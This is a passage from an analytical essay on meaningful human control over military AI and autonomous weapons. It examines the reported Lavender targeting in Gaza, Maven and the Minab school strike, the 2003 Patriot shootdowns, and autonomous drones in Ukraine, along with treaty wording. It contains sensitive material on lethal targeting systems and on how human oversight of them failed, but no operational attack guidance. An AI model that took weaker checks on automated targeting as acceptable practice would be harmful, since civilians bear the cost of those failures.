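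Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes. One officer said that most of them arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If ten of 100 marked people were marked in error and nine of those ten were men, the check would remove one error and leave nine among the remaining 99 people. It would leave five errors among 95 people if five of the ten were women.

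On this account, the approval didn't track the facts that mattered. If the man on the phone had been a civil defence worker instead of a militant, the officer would still have approved the strike. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said that bombs sometimes fell on a target's home when he wasn't there, because no one had checked in real time.

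The officers knew that the program made mistakes, and they say the army told them to treat its output essentially as an order, which is different from automation bias. In the experiments with Israeli personnel, participants were warier of software than of human analysts. An officer can be just as wary and still approve a target in 20 seconds if superiors require no further check and shout for more targets, so training operators to distrust software would not fix the problem.

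Some officers defended the system. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable point about anger, but it would support Lavender only if analysts doing the same job made more mistakes, and nobody has published the analysts' error rate. Before the war, officers had cross-checked the evidence against each senior militant and targeted only a few dozen people this way. Doing the same for junior militants would have meant far fewer strikes. The army was therefore reportedly choosing between speed and care, and it could have made the same choice without AI.

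### Who understood the error rate

If the officers are right, many people understood that about one target in ten was wrong. Tracing also requires that at least one of them accepted responsibility for this, and it is less clear that anyone did. One officer said that he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Another added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and only later saw this as a serious decision.

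The person who approved the general use of Lavender's lists would be the best candidate, since they presumably knew the sample's result and had the authority to demand better checks. But no one has publicly named this person, and the IDF denies that the list existed as the officers describe it, so no one has publicly answered for the error rate.

The case also raises the problem of the criminal commander again. Suppose a senior officer knew about the errors, wanted the strikes anyway and privately accepted responsibility. Lavender would then be under meaningful human control according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasoning, but not on Veluwenkamp's reading. An army that relied on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account could therefore admit everything the officers alleged and still claim to have been in control.

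### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use computers to find objects in drone video and other imagery. Google worked on it but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Military Times, it also classifies targets, recommends weapons, prepares strike plans, and uses the language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its technology.

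On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American military investigators said US forces were probably responsible. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016.

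Sources disagree about the number of deaths. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites Iranian state media for a figure of at least 168 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died. The Military Times and Decoder figures could both be right if the rest of the dead were adults, but the Iranian state media figure contradicts The Decoder's.

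The explanation for the strike comes from press reports, not from a published investigation. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

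No public evidence establishes that AI played any part in the choice of the school. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon about this in March 2026, and by September it still hadn't released its findings. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame and not AI. That fits the reports of outdated data, but it doesn't show that the target never passed through Maven. There are at least three possibilities:

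1. Staff took the target from the old database without any help from AI.
2. Maven or Claude ranked or passed on a target that the database already listed wrongly.
3. AI misidentified the school from images or other data.

The reports make the third possibility less likely, but they don't distinguish between the first two.

Published accuracy figures for Maven don't help much, because they measure only how well it recognises objects. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. A program could identify every building in Minab as a building without detecting that one of them had become a school.

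### A tracking failure without an AI error

The tracking condition applies to a whole targeting system, including its people and records. One part of the American system registered the change at Minab, but the part commanders used to choose targets didn't. The system therefore failed to track a fact that decided whether the attack was lawful. It would have failed in the same way even if every program had worked as designed.

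The failure had causes besides old photographs. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was taken after the wall between the school and the base was built, and in the same year an analyst was able to see that the site had changed. The main target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

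The Tomahawk was not a new or unpredictable weapon, and Cummings had used it as her example of one that deserved certification against fixed targets. According to the available reports, the process failed at confirming that the target was legitimate, as it had before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The analyst who knew about the change didn't order the strike, and the commander responsible for the strike apparently didn't know about the change. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of programmers and commanders who each meet half of the condition. The commander may still have been able to find out. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it. Jack Shanahan, a retired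 general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

AI might have contributed by increasing the number of targets, even if it made no mistake. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff could have prepared the files months in advance, and many people could have worked at once, so that pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But if the software produced so many targets that reviewers had less time for each, they were less likely to find the old error.

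More automation could also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts suggest that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to review. The school had its own website, so such a check might well have found it. This supports Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, as long as someone has the time and authority to act on the warning.

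### Barisha, where Maven found the vehicle

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, does describe a role for Maven in an earlier strike, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

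If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which was its task. But the commander needed to know whether the people inside were a threat, and detecting a vehicle can't show that, so a more accurate detector would have led him to the same car.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars also used Manson's reporting to look for a wider effect on civilians. According to her book, Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The table's deaths per strike are calculated from the two rows above them.

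| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes on average. This second part is uncertain, because the shares in the last row amount to about 9 of 64 strikes and roughly 31 of 153, and a difference of that size between such small groups could easily arise by chance.

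The United States had also changed its rules for strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike even if AI contributed nothing. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers two sets of rules.

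Maven could have caused some of the increase, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. Comparing the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months just afterwards would partly separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

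The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a more careful conclusion than its headline suggests. The figures support this conclusion and are equally inconclusive about whether Maven increased harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its reply, as reported, contains no figures from Somalia.

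### What an approval proves

The Pentagon answers concerns about Maven by saying that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the military follows the law and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. This is a clear and sensible position on legal responsibility, but it doesn't address whether the responsible person knew enough to decide well. At Minab, a commander could have made every decision without knowing that there was a school at those coordinates.

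Witnesses made this point in September 2026 at a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she argued that people who approve strikes often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted armed forces to test these systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them.

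The commission opened with a story about human judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison relied on seeing a face, which an officer reading a list of names cannot do. But the story was chosen because it ended well, and seeing a target does not always prevent a mistake. In 1994, American pilots shot down two of their own army's helicopters while looking at them.

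Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned the commission against treating AI as the source of every problem. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, he said, the machine works within limits that people have set. Mysyshyn similarly said that AI would not correct assumptions that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Both points apply to Lavender, where people reportedly set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and chose to check only whether the target was a man.

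Mysyshyn is right that a record of an officer pressing a button doesn't show whether the officer checked carefully for an hour or didn't check at all. But she wasn't describing Minab, and testimony at a hearing isn't evidence about any particular strike.

### Where scholars disagree

Several scholars agree that a human in the loop is not enough, but they differ on where control should come from. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, concentrate on the person who reviews the recommendation. They think this person should act as a fail-safe and catch mistakes that the software can't. The reviewer must therefore be able to judge whether the software's conclusions are true, foresee the likely effects of an attack and reject bad advice. Without these abilities, they say, human approval is only a "procedural façade of control".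 A reviewer who catches mistakes would help a system track the facts, although they don't use the terms tracking and tracing.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. In a nuclear attack the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. They argue that commanders in Gaza induced a shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. The distinction is useful because commanders can remove a shortage they created. If reviewers lacked time before the strike on Minab, the shortage was probably induced too, since the school was a fixed site and the United States and Israel chose when to launch their first strikes.

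Their legal conclusion about Lavender is less secure. They argue that an army that accepts a 10 per cent error rate is virtually certain to attack unlawful targets and therefore breaks the rules on distinction and proportionality. But any army that carries out thousands of strikes is virtually certain to hit some of the wrong people, however careful it is. If the officers are right, the case against the IDF is stronger under the duty of precaution, because analysts could have caught some of the errors by checking the evidence and the army didn't require them to.

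DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop and focus on how far people keep control over a process or system. This approach suits Minab better than a focus on the final reviewer, because the official target file was wrong and an officer who spent an hour on it might still have approved the strike. Lavender fits Amoroso and colleagues' approach better, since the officers say they could have looked at the underlying intelligence but didn't have to.

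*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that reasons don't always favour one course of action over the others, and argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose an officer could reasonably either approve a strike or wait for a better moment, and she approves it because the software put it at the top of the list. Her decision fits the relevant reasons, but waiting would have fitted them too, so the fit doesn't show that her judgement made the difference. More time and better training might not help. This is a real problem for judgements of proportionality, but it doesn't explain the alleged misidentifications in Gaza or the strike on Minab, where the reviewers' first task was to establish a fact.

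### Records that would settle the cases

| Case | What remains disputed or unknown | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Whether analysts examined each target independently | Logs showing how long analysts spent on each target and which evidence they opened; the order approving Lavender's use; the scoring rules for the sample; the threshold on each day |
| Minab | Whether AI suggested, ranked or passed on the school as a target | Maven's logs for those coordinates; every change to the database entry; the vetting record; the Pentagon's findings |
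| Barisha | Why the commander judged the vehicle to be a threat | The video, Maven's alert, the radio traffic and the second review |
| Somalia | Whether strikes that used Maven harmed more civilians than comparable strikes that didn't | A list of strikes showing which used Maven, which rules applied and what harm investigators found |

Some of these records may not exist. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. The law doesn't specifically require the Pentagon to include this information in its annual reports on civilian casualties, but Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that it should. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to check after its strikes whether AI-assisted systems had identified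 the targets correctly.

The Pentagon has been losing the capacity to deal with civilian harm. Its inspector general reported in May 2026 that staff who did this work had left or moved to other jobs, and that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended.

Armed forces would need more than a list of AI-assisted strikes to explain them. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Armed forces would therefore need to save the data, the software version and its output at the time of each strike, because investigators may not be able to recreate them later.

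## Weapons that choose their targets after launch

The question with Lavender and Maven was how much control a person exercised by approving each target. A weapon that selects its own targets after launch doesn't wait for approval, so people can control it only through what they decide beforehand and what they can still do afterwards. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) similarly argues that operators must be able to predict how a system will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it does. He considers only what makes control effective, not moral responsibility, so a weapon could meet his standard and still fail the tracing condition.

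Scharre also defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person corrects a failure. Suppose a defence gun starts firing at the wrong objects, one every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and switch it off. It will fire at about three objects. Without a supervisor, it could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition or targets.

### Guns that fire at incoming missiles

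Close-in defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, protect a ship or base against missiles that have got past its other defences. A radar detects an object approaching at high speed, and a computer aims the gun and can fire it without a person's approval. These guns are autonomous weapon systems, but many people who object to other autonomous weapons accept them.

They have several reasons. Few things other than weapons fly fast and low straight at a warship, so the class of targets is narrow. The guns have a short range, so the crew has only a small area to keep clear of friendly aircraft and boats. An operator watches the gun and can switch it off. And if the gun works as intended, it destroys a missile with nobody on board, so objections about respect for the people targeted hardly apply.

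Operators may also have no time to give permission. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew has set its Aegis system to wait for an operator's approval, although the system can launch defensive missiles automatically. Chinese missiles approach at three times the speed of sound. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than five seconds left, and the missiles hit the ship. The story is fictional, but a missile at that speed does cover about 5 km in five seconds. Montgomery, a US Navy officer, uses the story to argue that American policy assumes more time than crews will have.

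Montgomery also explains that a captain might choose the slower setting in a tense period of peace, when an accidental launch could lead to a real conflict. Before any missile appears, the captain has to weigh that risk against the risk of reacting too late. For these weapons, most of the human judgement goes into deciding when to turn on the automatic mode.

The gun detects speed and direction, not hostility itself. These are a good guide to hostility on the open sea during an attack, but would be a poor one beside a busy airport.

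### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that launches missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main task was to stop incoming missiles, as a defence gun does, but it covered a much larger area than a gun, and that area was full of friendly aircraft. Patriot units shot down two of these aircraft, killing three people.

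The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radars, like the radar-hunting drone. The crew used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a signal friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, in line with their rules of engagement, and killed both men on board.

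The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and the missing IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer was relying on cues that usually accompany a missile, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

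The crew had little information that could have helped them correct the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

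On this account, the crew launched the missile, so the Tornado case resembles Sharkey's example of an operator who approves a target that software has proposed, and the outcome is what he would expect. It is not a clear example of a weapon firing without approval.

The second shootdown was more automatic. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, worked on the Army's response to the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the second one to an attempt to add a human check. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby, so that even in automatic mode nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look. Then interference caused a radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant only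 to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The tactical director either didn't know what "ready" would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. Patriot was not a learning machine, so Roff and Danks's worry about adaptive weapons doesn't explain this accident. Anyone who understood the system's settings could have predicted the launch, but even a predictable weapon can surprise operators who haven't learned how it works.

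### Why a rare error mattered so much

Patriot's record looks good when measured by errors per flight. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days it examined. Two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, although not every aircraft passed near a Patriot battery. In the same period, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly succeeded each time.

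But a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an alarm is false. Suppose the software wrongly classified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate). In 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms, compared with nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. There were actually 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Training crews to trust the system made some sense for a heavy missile attack, in which most alarms would be real, but much less when there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

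The Defense Science Board concluded that operators needed more involvement and control. Hawley is less sure this would be enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that almost never requires intervention. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm human operators, so defending against one requires a high degree of automation. For other situations, he wants crews to study difficult cases so that they learn when to doubt the system. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

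### Who answered for the deaths

The two governments emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. US Central Command pointed to the failed IFF equipment, found no negligence by the crew and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and how the Army had programmed, trained and equipped it.

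Accounts of the F/A-18 case also conflict. Military investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*), but their published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

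If the crews don't deserve the blame, the people who decided how to use Patriot and train its crews are better candidates. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on this mode would cause trouble, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. He understood the danger but had no authority over how the Army used the weapon, and those with authority ignored his warning. The tracing condition is supposed to prevent this split between understanding and authority. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could add that there was no responsibility gap, because some of those officials were indirectly to blame.

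### Loitering munitions

The crew of a defence gun can clear the area around it, but the operators of a loitering munition may not be able to see the land it searches, so they have to rely on intelligence about who is there. Some loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, attack radars and select a target by its signal. Others use cameras, so they can search for many more kinds of target.

The Russian V2U belongs to this second group. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes it in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. The drone can navigate, recognise and track objects, and select potential targets by itself. Versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment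 that would suggest an operator was in control.

A camera could help a weapon track more of the relevant facts, such as a school bus beside the target or a crew with their hands up, which the radar-hunting drone cannot detect. But this helps only if the software changes the weapon's behaviour in response, and nothing in the public descriptions of the V2U suggests that it does. The camera also makes the class of targets wider and less certain than the radar-hunting drone's, because many civilian lorries look like military ones, while very few civilian vehicles carry an air-defence radar.

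McAuliffe reports that Russian officials understand human control as the ability to alter or deactivate a system or to limit its targets, and don't stress approval of each target. Without a radio link, nobody can deactivate the V2U in flight. So even by Russia's standard, control over the later versions would depend almost entirely on limits people set before launch.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

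Jamming has made some autonomy attractive to both sides in Ukraine. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by live video and can lose the picture just before impact. In November 2025, according to Salon, a Ukrainian drone of this kind lost its link and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. The software guided the drone only for the last part of the flight. The drone doesn't count as an autonomous weapon system because the operator had selected the target.

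Ukraine is now buying this capability on a larger scale. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) describes tests by Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology group, and the defence ministry. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without further help from the pilot. Six of the seven passed. Brave1 says the operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode.

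At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Little is likely to change in that time compared with the two hours the radar-hunting drone spends searching. But civilians could still come close to the target. The reported test criteria cover only whether the drones complete their attacks, so a drone would earn no credit for breaking off when a bus pulls up beside the tank.

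The distinction between following a target and selecting one is less clear when the software loses sight of the target. Suppose a tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side. If the drone locks on to the tractor, the software has chosen a new target, whatever the operator intended.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert says that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and that the drone then searches for the target and identifies it independently, even if contact is lost. He says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, because an operator is still needed. But if the drone also attacks without approval, it is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, like the radar-hunting drone. The expert warns that an error on a long flight, such as 200 km, could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

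### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 establishes

Whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon depends partly on the definition. In *Meaningful human command*, Hepworth and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. If a weapon only has to select and attack targets without further intervention, armed forces have had fully autonomous weapons for decades, because defence guns and the Harpy would qualify. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of growing reports that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield, but didn't name a case.

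The best-documented recent case is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, people sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station and its software chose the exact point to hit. The onboard module was not encrypted, so investigators could see which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

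A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. They may be the first, but the case provides little evidence of how well software selects targets, because people had already chosen the petrol station and the three died when the drone crashed on the way to it. The main evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, though Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its hardware.

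| Case | What people reportedly chose | What software reportedly chose | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone, November 2025 | The vehicle | Only the path for the last part of the flight | Whether the vehicle was a tank |
| Russian V2U, in combat since February 2025 | When to launch, and perhaps the area | The target | Wreckage shows what a drone could do, but not how it selected a particular target |
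| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | The aim point | Whether choosing a point within a chosen site counts as selecting a target |
| Ukrainian drone in Crimea, date not given | Unclear | The target | The claim comes from a former defence minister |
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Unclear | Perhaps the soldiers they killed | People may have programmed the attack in advance |

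There is fairly good evidence that both countries have drones able to attack without a person approving the target, and that Russia has used some in combat. There is much weaker evidence that software independently chose the people or vehicle hit in any particular strike. A drone without an antenna might have searched for a target, or it might have flown to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Salon also reports that drones with autonomous functions appear to be a small share of the millions the two sides have used.

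### Which limits do the work

Scharre thinks forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea where there are no civilians, if they limited the weapons enough in time and space. The table uses the radar-hunting drone to show what each limit contributes. It starts with a commander who wants to obey the law and launches the drone over farmland with several villages, then changes one limit at a time. The writers named don't discuss these versions, so the verdicts are inferences from their arguments.

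| Version of the drone | Tracking and tracing | Asaro and Sharkey | Roorda | Roff and Danks, for troops nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: farmland with villages, one radar signal, two hours, no recall | Fails tracking | Reject | Hard to justify | Can rely on it if tested and if they know its limits |
| Area: desert that is very probably empty | Could pass | Reject | Accept | Same as the original |
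| Target: any vehicle its camera classes as military | Fails tracking more often | Reject | Harder to justify | Less reason to rely on it |
| Time: ten minutes | Still fails tracking | Reject | Easier to justify | Have to keep clear for less time |
| Abort: an operator sees the target by video and can call off the attack | Could pass if the operator has enough time | Reject, unless the drone waits for a decision | Easier to justify | Safer if the operator knows where they are |

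Moving the search to an empty desert helps most with tracking, because most of the facts that the drone doesn't respond to are absent there. However, the drone could still attack a crew that had surrendered. The move doesn't change Asaro and Sharkey's verdict, because the radar vehicle still has a crew.

A shorter search reduces the risk that the situation changes after launch. At the invented rate of civilian arrivals used earlier, the chance that someone enters an empty site falls from about 18 per cent in two hours to about 1.7 per cent in ten minutes. But a shorter search doesn't protect people who were already there at launch, so ten minutes over a village can be more dangerous for civilians than two hours over a desert.

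The type of target matters most to the soldiers nearby. They can hide from a weapon that targets radars by switching their radars off, but they can't easily hide lorries from a weapon that recognises them by their appearance. The Tornado's crew were similarly exposed because Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that, once the aircraft's IFF had failed, an ordinary descent towards their own base met those criteria.

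An abort button seems the most direct remedy, but it is of little use unless someone can see what is wrong and has practised intervening. The Patriot crews nominally had the ability to abort. One crew had a minute, incomplete information and training to trust the machine. In the other case, the Army board believed that there was enough evidence to stop the missile in flight, but nobody did. An abort button also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so a drone with this safeguard needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. If the drone continues its attack, the enemy can remove the safeguard by jamming. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can protect every radar with a jammer, a military disadvantage that a commander may not accept.

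Limits on a single drone also don't restrict how many drones an army launches. A drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one wrongful strike, but Scharre warns that weapons of the same type can share a fault and fail together. If 200 drones mistook a common civilian signal for an enemy radar, they could hit 200 civilian vehicles before anyone understood the error, even if each drone stayed within its permitted area and time. A commander could reduce this risk by launching a few drones first and checking what they hit before sending the rest.

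## Human control in law and policy

A rule could set in advance where the radar-hunting drone may search, for how long, what it may attack and who must be able to stop it. States have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and bans or restricts weapons they consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In September 2026 the states agreed on a non-binding report that calls for control and human judgment over autonomous weapons. In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

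### What the different wordings would permit

"Meaningful human control", as Article 36 first defined it, requires a person with adequate information to start each attack. The United States instead requires, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 version of the directive was still in effect.

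This standard is easier to meet. It concerns a weapon's design, so a weapon could meet it even if its users never exercised the judgment the design allows. It mentions judgment but not control, and a commander can judge carefully before a launch without having any power over what happens next. It also leaves open what counts as appropriate.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the weapons are. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, also called "human out of the loop", selects its own targets. Yet a Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that the department's position in the directive is that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The two descriptions are consistent only if activating a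 weapon counts as being in the loop, a standard that would also cover a soldier who lays a landmine.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts who ran the Geneva talks, used both nouns, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations repeatedly complained that this was vague. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that a badly considered definition would be worse than none, because it could mislead the states that later had to apply it. The worry is reasonable, but leaving the phrase undefined lets each state decide whether its own weapons comply.

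The last column of the table infers a verdict from each wording:

| Wording | What it requires | Would it permit the radar-hunting drone? |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (Article 36, 2013) | An informed person starts each attack | Perhaps over an empty desert, if the whole search counts as one attack |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (United States) | The design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment | Yes, if the Pentagon considers the decision to launch sufficient |
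| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Geneva draft) | Enough judgement and control, in the circumstances, for the attack to be lawful | Probably over an empty desert; much harder to justify over villages |

### How the Geneva draft compares with the philosophical accounts

The December 2025 draft doesn't mention tracking or tracing, and it cites no philosophers. Some of its measures still resemble their conditions:

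| Idea | Closest measure in the draft | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The weapon doesn't have to respond if civilians arrive or a crew surrenders |
| Tracking human reasons | "Due regard for ethical considerations"; no significant change to the mission's parameters without a human | Whose reasons take priority |
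| Tracing | A responsible chain of command, with training in the weapon's abilities and limits | Any check that the person who answers for an attack really understands the weapon |
| Trust | Realistic testing and understandable interfaces | How reliable the weapon must be, and whether nearby soldiers know why it acts as it does |
| Automation bias | Measures to reduce it "as much as possible" | A minimum time for reviewing a target |
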